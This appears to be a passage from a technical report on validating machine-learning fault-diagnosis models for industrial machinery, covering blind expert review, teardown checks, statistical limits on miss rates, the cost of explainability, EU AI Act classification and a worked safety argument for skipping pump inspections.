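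The wrong rate has to be one that the fault could not plausibly produce. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Algorithms for Bearing Fault Diagnostics* (2019), the usual formulas assume that the balls roll without sliding, so real fault frequencies can differ from calculated ones, and several faults at once can add further frequencies. The correct response also depends on what the model is for. Impacts at 90 a second in a real pump would mean that something was knocking, so a general anomaly detector should raise an alarm, but a diagnosis of an outer-ring fault would be wrong.

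Simulated faults do not exactly match real ones. *Integrating Expert Knowledge with Domain Adaptation for Unsupervised Fault Diagnosis* compared synthetic and real inner-race faults and found that the main peaks lined up only roughly. A model might miss a simulated fault because the simulation is poor, or detect it and still miss natural damage. The test is most useful for identifying models that ignore the rate of the impacts altogether.

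*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* adds a physical check to every prediction. Its network outputs a fault frequency along with the fault type, and the software compares that frequency with the one calculated from the bearing's geometry and the shaft speed. A large gap suggests that the diagnosis is wrong. The gap separated wrong diagnoses from right ones with an AUROC of 0.970 on one dataset and 0.871 on another. The network's confidence score separated them better, with AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.969, but the gap was still useful among high-confidence predictions, where the confidence score is least informative.

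The check is not fully independent, because the network computes the fault type and the frequency from the same internal features. A network that recognised a particular bearing could therefore give a wrong diagnosis and a frequency consistent with it. Measuring the peak directly in the envelope spectrum would avoid this problem.

### Experts who have not seen the answer

Calculated frequencies don't help much with diffuse wear, or with a gearbox in which dozens of parts vibrate at once. Engineers then have to use their judgement, which is a poor test of the model if they already know its prediction. An analyst who has just read "outer-ring fault" will look hardest at the outer-ring frequency and may well see a peak that isn't there.

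In a blind review, at least two analysts diagnose the same recordings without seeing the model's output or each other's diagnoses. The recordings should include healthy machines and cases on which the model was unsure. The plant first compares the analysts' diagnoses with each other, because if the analysts disagree, the model's agreement with one of them is weak evidence that the model is right.

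Simple percentages exaggerate agreement when faults are rare. Suppose each of two analysts calls 10 of 100 recordings faulty, but they agree on only five of these. They also agree that 85 recordings are healthy, so they agree on 90 per cent of cases. Two analysts who each picked ten recordings at random would be expected to agree on 82 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

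Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.44, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The analysts agree much less well than the raw agreement rate of 90 per cent suggests. Even a high kappa would not prove them right, because analysts who learned from the same textbook can make the same mistake.

### What engineers find when they open the machine

The best way to check a diagnosis is to record it and then take the machine apart. *Wind Turbine Gearbox Condition Monitoring Round Robin Study* (Sheng, 2012) describes a test of this kind at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). A gearbox from a 750-kilowatt wind turbine had lost its oil twice in the field, which damaged its gears and bearings. NREL ran it on a test stand, at no more than half its rated power to avoid destroying it, and recorded vibration with 12 sensors. Sixteen teams, seven from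 universities and nine from companies, had two months to analyse the data. They knew the gearbox's design, but NREL did not tell them where the damage was or how bad it was until they had submitted their diagnoses.

The best team found five of the seven damaged places, and most teams missed more damage than they falsely reported. Even five of seven may overstate the analysts' ability to detect damage, because the count left out damage they considered undetectable. After the gearbox had been taken apart, all the teams agreed that these seven were the cases vibration analysis could have detected. The test also covered only one gearbox, which had known oil losses, so it can't measure how often the teams would raise a false alarm about a sound one.

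The teams could refine their analysis after they learned what was damaged, and Sheng keeps the blind results separate. The separation matters because a gearbox spectrum has so many peaks that an analyst who knows which bearing is damaged can usually find a peak that fits the damage.

NREL's *Wind Turbine Gearbox Condition Monitoring Vibration Analysis Benchmarking Datasets* says there have been very few efforts to validate commercial monitoring systems for wind turbines, perhaps because few suitable datasets are available.

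A plant can use its own repairs to check a model's diagnoses. Before a fitter opens a pump, the model's owner should record which part the model identifies as faulty, what kind of damage it predicts and how much wear will count as a fault. Ideally, the fitter should not know the diagnosis.

The plant also has to open some pumps that have not triggered an alarm, so that it can compare them with the pumps that have. For example, it might find damaged bearings in 14 of 20 pumps opened after alarms, and in 12 of 20 pumps of the same age without alarms. The alarms would then be of little use for identifying damaged bearings, because most old bearings in this plant are damaged whether or not there is an alarm.

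Inspection also can't show why the model was right. The fitter would find the same worn bearing whether the model had responded to the impacts or to a shortcut. Changing the speed or the simulated impact rate is more likely to reveal which it had responded to.

### A feed-water pump at a power plant

In *Bridging the Gap*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, Amin (2026) tried to validate explanations of an industrial model when no experts were available to judge them. The model predicts the position of the thrust bearing in a power plant's feed-water pumps. This bearing stops the shaft from sliding lengthwise, and its pads wear as it moves. The model's inputs are the bearing's previous position and the present and previous flow and head (the pressure increase the pump provides). Amin used one dataset from normal running, near the pump's most efficient operating point, and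 another from refuelling, when the pump runs further from that point and wears faster. Linear regression did best on both datasets, with an R² of 0.99, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for the two alternatives.

In place of experts, Amin used the pump affinity laws, which describe how a centrifugal pump responds to a change in speed:

Q₂/Q₁ = N₂/N₁

H₂/H₁ = (N₂/N₁)²

P₂/P₁ = (N₂/N₁)³

Here N is speed, Q is flow, H is head and P is power. A pump that turns 10 per cent faster delivers 10 per cent more flow and 21 per cent more head, and needs 33 per cent more power. Amin labelled each case by its change in power: red if above average, which may indicate inefficiency and wear, green if below average and cyan if exactly average. Each case also had a second label from the explanations, based on the sum of its SHAP values: red if positive, green if negative and cyan if zero. The two labels matched in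 71.2 per cent of cases.

Using established laws when experts are scarce is a good idea, but the 71.2 per cent is weak evidence for the explanations. A case's SHAP values add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction, so the second label records only whether the predicted position was above average, which anyone could calculate without SHAP. Even if the explanations had attributed the whole difference to the wrong input, the total and the label would have been the same.

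The physical label has problems too. A pump can draw more power simply because it is running faster, and the affinity laws do not account for bearing wear. Few cases will be exactly average, so nearly all must be red or green. If half the labels in each set were red, unrelated labels would match 50 per cent of the time, and 71.2 per cent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.42.

Amin attributes the mismatches to noisy data and to limitations of SHAP. Amin also repeated the exercise on the well-known iris flower dataset, where explanations matched botanical rules about petal size for 29 of 30 flowers (97 per cent). This result is reassuring about the method on easy data, but it comes from a different comparison and has little bearing on whether power is a good guide to wear in pumps.

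A simple behaviour test would have exposed an error in one of the thesis's explanations. Amin reports that, over the whole dataset, a higher previous position raises the predicted position, but interprets negative SHAP values in individual cases as meaning that a higher previous position lowers it. These claims contradict each other because a linear regression has one fixed weight for each input. The negative values more likely mean that the previous position was below average in those cases, which lowered the prediction. Raising the previous position slightly and running the model again would confirm that the prediction rises.

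The previous position was also the most important input in both datasets. The model may mostly be predicting that the bearing will stay where it is, which could be enough for an R² of 0.99 if the bearing moves slowly. Comparing it with a program that repeats the last position would show how much the flow and head contribute. Amin's plots of the predictions on the pump's performance curve are a more promising check. Pump engineers expect the bearing to move more when the pump runs far from its most efficient point, and they can see on the curve whether the model predicts this. The next step would be to measure the pads when somebody opens the pump.

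### When the model and the engineers disagree

The main objection to domain validation is that engineers can be wrong. Every team in the NREL study missed at least two of the seven damaged places, so a model that found all seven would have disagreed with every team. After the AW139 bearing failure, investigators found a warning in the position of the pilot's pedals, which few vibration analysts would have thought to check. If a plant rejected every model that relied on an unfamiliar signal, it would limit its models to what its engineers already knew, and those models would add little to the engineers' own rules.

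A model that disagrees with engineering knowledge is not necessarily wrong, but a developer could use that argument to defend any shortcut as a discovery. To test such a claim, the developer should predict what else would be true if the signal were real, before anyone collects the new data. For example, Chen and colleagues' network treated a steady 360 Hz tone as a sign of a healthy bearing. If the tone indicates health, it should fade as a bearing wears and appear in healthy bearings on other machines. If it comes from the test rig, it should remain when somebody fits a damaged bearing.

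A model that diagnoses an outer-ring fault from 76 impacts a second at every shaft speed is almost certainly wrong, because bearing geometry makes the impact rate depend on shaft speed. Attributing a fault to an unexpected component is less suspect, because the model may be contradicting only a diagram of the plant. Li and Groth point out that a physical connection in a diagram does not guarantee that one part affects another, and that maps of known fault paths are of limited use for faults nobody has seen.

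The plant can keep a list of cases in which the model and the engineers disagreed, and open as many of those machines for inspection as is practical. It learns more from these inspections than from opening machines on which everyone agrees. If the damage is mostly in machines that only the model flagged, the engineers can learn from the model. If those machines are mostly sound, the developer should check whether the model relies on a shortcut, meaning a pattern in the training data that does not reflect actual damage.

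## Deciding when to rely on a model in a high-risk setting

Most plants cannot open enough machines to prove a model right or wrong, so they have to decide from incomplete evidence how far to rely on it. How much evidence they need depends mostly on what happens when the model misses a fault.

### Three uses of the same model

Suppose technicians inspect every pump in a plant once a month and find 98 of every 100 developing bearing faults in time. A supplier offers a model that detected all 30 failures in its test, a result consistent with a true miss rate of up to 9.5 per cent. The plant could use the model to provide extra warnings alongside the inspections, to choose which pumps to inspect first each month, or to skip inspecting any pump that the model classifies as healthy. The table shows how many of 100 faults could go unnoticed if technicians find every fault that the model flags.

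| Use | Model misses 9.5% of faults | Model misses every fault |
|---|---|---|
| Extra warning | 2 at most | 2 |
| Choosing the order, with every pump still inspected each month | About 2 at most | About 2 |
| Permission to skip an inspection | 9.5 | 100 |

If a model is used as an extra warning, even a useless one leaves the plant about as safe as before, provided that technicians keep working as they did. But they may change how they work. If they came to trust the model and found only 90 of the 100 faults themselves, they and the model could both miss up to 9.5 of the 100, because faint faults are hard for both people and models to detect. False alarms also take up time that technicians could spend on other pumps. A silent trial can show in advance how many false alarms to expect.

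To use a model to choose the order of inspections, the plant needs evidence that the model tends to rank damaged pumps near the top. Suppose 4 of 40 pumps have faults and the technicians can inspect 10 pumps in the first week. A random order would put one of the faulty pumps in that week on average. A model that puts three in the first week is useful even if it ranks the fourth last. The technicians will still find the fourth by the end of the month, so the plant routinely learns about the model's mistakes.

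A plant needs much stronger evidence before it lets a model's prediction replace an inspection, because nobody will check the pumps that the model clears and find the faults it missed. The plant needs to establish an upper limit on the share of faults the model misses, on its own pumps and for every kind of fault that the inspection would have found. A technician may also notice an oil leak or a loose bolt, which a vibration model cannot detect.

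The inspection can also miss faults. If a fault becomes detectable only 15 days before failure, a monthly inspection has an even chance of falling within those 15 days, while a permanent sensor takes readings throughout. For such faults, a plant that keeps the inspection instead of switching to the model may be using the worse method. It should measure how well the inspection performs, which many plants have never done, and compare the model with that.

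### How many failures a test needs

If a model misses a share q of all failures, the probability that it catches n independent failures in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on q is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model catches all 30 failures in a test, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its miss rate is 9.5 per cent. A model that misses almost one failure in ten would still catch all 30 about one time in 20. Reducing the limit to 1 per cent takes 299 failures without a miss, and more if the model misses one.

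| Upper limit on the miss rate | Failures needed with no misses | Failures needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

A good model can easily fail such a test. If a model's true miss rate is 0.5 per cent, half the permitted 1 per cent, its chance of catching 299 failures in a row is only about 22 per cent. A developer who is confident in a model should therefore plan a larger test that allows a few misses, and fix the number of failures in the test, the alarm threshold and the minimum warning time in advance. These figures no longer apply if the developer adjusts the threshold after a miss or stops testing when the results look good.

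### Why segments of one recording are not separate failures

A developer with recordings of 30 bearing failures can cut each one into 100 segments and report 3,000 correct results. The upper limit on the miss rate would be 0.1 per cent if these results were independent, but they are far from independent because each set of 100 comes from one damaged bearing. The repeated recordings of the six healthy Paderborn bearings have the same problem.

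Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in groups:

effective number = N/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

N is the total number of segments, k is the number from each failure, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same failure. ρ is 0 if those results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

| Correlation (ρ) | Effective number of results | Approximate upper limit on the miss rate |
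|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 59 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

Even a weak correlation makes the limit about ten times higher. When a model has no misses, the developer cannot estimate the correlation from the test because every result is the same. The cautious choice is then to assume ρ = 1, which means counting failures instead of segments.

Counting failures is also more useful to a planner than measuring the share of segments the model labels correctly, because the planner needs to know whether an alarm will come early enough before a failure. A model that flags only 40 of the 100 segments may still give ample warning.

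Failures on different machines can also be related. If ten of the 30 bearings failed because of one bad batch of grease, the test contains closer to 21 independent failures than 30, and the limit rises to about 13 per cent.

### When an explanation is worth some lost accuracy

A company may have to choose between an accurate black-box model and a less accurate one that people can understand. Hughes, Perinpanayagam and Ball (2025), in *Cost-Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance*, treat this as a question of money. Let f be the cost of an unexpected failure and m the cost of the maintenance that prevents one. Each correct alarm saves f − m, and each false alarm wastes m. With TP correct alarms and FP false ones, a model pays for itself if

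TP × (f − m) > FP × m

which rearranges to

m/f < TP/(TP + FP)

Acting on a model's alarms saves money when its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is greater than the cost of the maintenance divided by the cost of a failure. If 15 per cent of the alarms are correct, a failure must cost more than about 6.7 times as much as the maintenance.

In this framework, an explanation earns its keep by making maintenance cheaper, for instance by directing the fitter to the right part. Suppose it reduces the cost from m to αm. Hughes and colleagues divide the resulting saving by that of a perfect model without explanations. Their ratio can be written with recall R (the share of failures caught) and precision P:

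ratio = R × (1 − α(m/f)/P) ÷ (1 − m/f)

The explainable model is the better choice if its ratio is higher than that of the black box, for which α is 1. The denominators cancel, which leaves

R₁ × (1 − α(m/f)/P₁) > R₂ × (1 − (m/f)/P₂)

with 1 for the explainable model and 2 for the black box.

One example uses published results on car-engine faults. For one fault, a neural network had a precision of 0.9986 and a linear model 0.647. The linear model would match the network if its explanations reduced maintenance costs by 35.3 per cent.

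In the other example, which concerns remaining life, the researchers simulated 300 components and two sets of predictions, one more accurate than the other, and treated a predicted failure within 14 days as an alarm. When maintenance cost half as much as a failure, the less accurate predictions needed a 37 per cent reduction in maintenance costs to match the more accurate ones. When maintenance cost less than 22 per cent as much as a failure, they could not match them even if maintenance became free. Because the researchers made up the prediction errors, these figures illustrate how the formula behaves but don't measure how much explanations save in practice.

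That lower limit matters most in high-risk settings, where a failure costs far more than maintenance. Suppose a black-box model predicts 98 of 100 failures and a readable model predicts 95. Each raises 200 alarms, and maintenance costs £5,000.

| Cost of a failure | Saving with the black box | Saving with the readable model | Reduction in maintenance costs needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | £960,000 | £900,000 | 6% |
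| £1,000,000 | £97 million | £94 million | Impossible |

If a failure costs £1 million, the readable model saves at most £95 million, even if maintenance is free. Above about £333,000 per failure, the three extra failures it misses cost more than any explanation can save. On this criterion, the case for preferring a model because it gives explanations is weakest when failures are expensive, which is also when people most often ask for explanations.

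However, the calculation assumes that both recall figures will hold in the plant. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the black box relies on a shortcut that will stop working, after which it would catch only 60 failures. It would then catch an average of 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 60, or 94.2, which is fewer than the readable model's 95. The readable model is the better choice if that chance is above about 8 per cent. The main value of a readable model in a high-risk setting may therefore be protection against a misleading test score, which the formula leaves out. The model provides this protection only if someone reading it would notice the shortcut, and people often miss such shortcuts.

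The basic criterion also compares the model with doing no preventive maintenance. Because precision leaves out missed failures, a model that misses nearly all of them can still meet the criterion. A plant that already finds 98 of 100 faults by inspection is choosing between its inspections and the model. Replacing the inspections with the readable model would save the cost of inspecting but lead to three more failures, which would cost £3 million in this example.

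False alarms may also cost less than the criterion assumes, because a quick look often shows that no repair is necessary. Hughes and colleagues allow for this by multiplying FP by λ, the cost of an inspection as a share of the cost of maintenance. For the model that catches 90 failures with 495 false alarms, a λ of 0.1 raises the maximum permitted m/f from 0.15 to 0.65. They also warn that faults must be as common in the test as they are in the plant, because precision changes with prevalence.

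### When the EU AI Act applies to a maintenance model

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, a legal category that does not cover every dangerous machine. The classification of maintenance models depends on the meaning of "safety component", which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* clarified when it amended the Act in July 2026. A component counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only to improve efficiency or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

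A maintenance model can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or pressure equipment, that EU law requires a third party to assess. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list the detection of worn parts whose failure could hurt someone as a safety function, and missed faults (false negatives) as a possible malfunction. The Commission published the draft in May, before the amendment, so the details may change.

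A model can also be high-risk if it is a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limit this category to operators that a member state has designated as critical entities. A model that detects worn parts also counts as a safety component, but the assessment should consider whether a backup system could prevent harm.

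The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives two examples of predictive maintenance that the Commission does not consider high-risk. One is a road-maintenance model that is only one of several safety measures. The other analyses data from a gas pipeline whose existing safety systems work independently of the model. Both resemble the use of a model as an extra warning. If the gas company stopped inspecting the pipeline because of the model's predictions, the model would probably count as high-risk.

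The Act treats some of the most dangerous industries separately. According to the European Commission, its infrastructure category excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production, but may include those in a nuclear plant's electrical equipment. Most of the Act does not apply directly to aviation or, since July, to machinery. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. It must also add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

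The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for products. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. Plants with older models will need to know whether retraining counts as a significant change.

The July amendment did not change Articles 13 to 15. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who are able to understand the system's limits, resist over-relying on it, and override or stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout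 the system's life, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

These articles set no minimum accuracy and prescribe no method of explanation, so a developer could choose a readable model, or a black box with good instructions and strong test results. The developer would need more than a SHAP chart to meet Article 15 and more than a high score to meet Articles 13 and 14.

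### Aviation, functional safety and nuclear power

Long before the current interest in machine learning, aviation regulators had to consider whether inspections could be skipped. In its guidance on helicopter monitoring systems, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses "credit" to mean approval to add to, replace or intervene in accepted maintenance practice. The FAA expects stronger evidence when a failure would have more severe consequences.

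In its 2024 guidance on machine learning in general, EASA asks developers for evidence about their data, training and test performance, and for explanations suited to engineers and to users. If a model cannot be fully explained, developers can reduce the remaining risk with measures such as limits on its use or an independent monitor. The FAA's 2024 roadmap is less specific. In it, the FAA distinguishes models that are fixed before approval from those that keep learning in service, and favours gaining experience with lower-risk uses first.

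Functional-safety standards cover equipment that must work correctly to prevent an accident, such as an automatic shutdown. The main standard, IEC 61508, classifies functions that act only on demand by their probability of failing when needed. The lowest safety level allows a probability from 1 to 10 per cent, and the next from 0.1 to 1 per cent. A model that caught 30 failures out of 30 would barely fall within the lowest level, because the upper limit on its miss rate is 9.5 per cent. Even this comparison is generous to the model, since the probability must also cover the sensor, the wiring and the response to the alarm. The standard also sets requirements for how engineers develop the software, and a good test result does not replace them. A 2024 technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC discusses how to apply these ideas to AI. It treats explainability as one of several relevant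 properties but sets no requirements.

The British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper of non-binding principles on AI in 2024. They say more care is needed when a failure would have worse consequences and when the AI can do more without a person. They also expect developers to design the surrounding system so that it stays safe when the AI fails. Like EASA, they allow for a model that nobody can fully explain, but the developer then has to rely more on the plant's other defences.

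### A safety argument for one oil pump

In this example, a pump supplies lubricating oil to a power station's turbine. Technicians check the pump's vibration every month, and the plant wants to skip every second check when the model finds no fault. A standby pump starts automatically if the oil pressure drops. The figures below are invented, but a plant could make the same argument using its own figures.

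The plant's claim is that undetected bearing faults will cut off the turbine's oil less than once in 10,000 years. It calculates the risk as

yearly risk = rate of bearing faults × model's miss rate × chance that the standby pump fails

This cautiously assumes that the remaining checks find nothing. If the pump develops a bearing fault once every 20 years on average, the fault rate is 0.05 a year. The table shows the highest miss rate that would meet the target, and how many independent failures the model would have to catch without a miss to demonstrate a miss rate that low.

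| Chance that the standby pump fails | Highest acceptable miss rate | Failures needed with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 14 |
| 1 in 10 | 2% | 149 |
| No standby pump | 0.2% | 1,497 |

The supplier has records of 30 independent failures in pumps of the same design, and the model gave at least 14 days' warning of each. The upper limit on its miss rate is therefore 9.5 per cent. That limit is acceptable if the standby pump fails no more than once in every 100 times it is needed, but not if it fails once in ten. A plant without a standby pump would need almost 50 times as many such records to rely on the model, so it should keep the monthly checks.

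The argument now depends as much on the standby pump as on the model, and the same statistics apply to both. Showing that the standby pump fails less than once in 100 starts takes 299 successful starts, or about 25 years of monthly tests on one pump, so the plant would have to use records from many similar pumps. It also has to consider causes that could disable both pumps at once. Dirty oil, for example, could damage the bearings of both, and a short test start might not reveal the damage. If dirty oil makes the standby pump's chance of failure one in ten, the 30 failures are no longer enough. The plant could filter and regularly test the oil, or supply each pump from a separate tank.

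The 30 failures are also relevant only if this pump resembles the others. Engineers can compare the pumps' speeds, loads, bearings and sensor positions. They can also add simulated impacts to this pump's healthy recordings to check that the model responds to the right fault frequencies. A silent trial can show that the sensor and software work on this pump. Explanations help engineers decide which of these tests to run, but they do not lower the 9.5 per cent limit because they add no failures to the record.

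The plant should write down in advance when it will return to monthly checks. It should do so immediately if:

- the sensor stops sending usable data for more than a day;
- the pump runs at a speed or load outside the range of the 30 records;
- the standby pump fails a test start or is out of service for repair.

The monthly checks can stop again once the plant has corrected the problem. Other events undermine the argument itself, and the plant should then withdraw permission to skip checks until it has new evidence:

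- anyone finds serious damage in a pump that the same version of the model had classified as healthy, at this plant or elsewhere;
- the plant changes the type of bearing, the lubricant or the position of the sensor;
- the supplier retrains the model or changes its alarm threshold.

One missed failure in 31 would put the statistical limit at about 14 per cent, still below 20 per cent. The plant should nevertheless withdraw permission to skip the monthly checks until engineers know the cause, because the miss may involve a kind of fault that was absent from the first 30 failures, and the model might miss every fault of that kind. The engineer on shift should be able to restore the checks without approval from the model's supplier or the manager whose budget benefits from skipping them.
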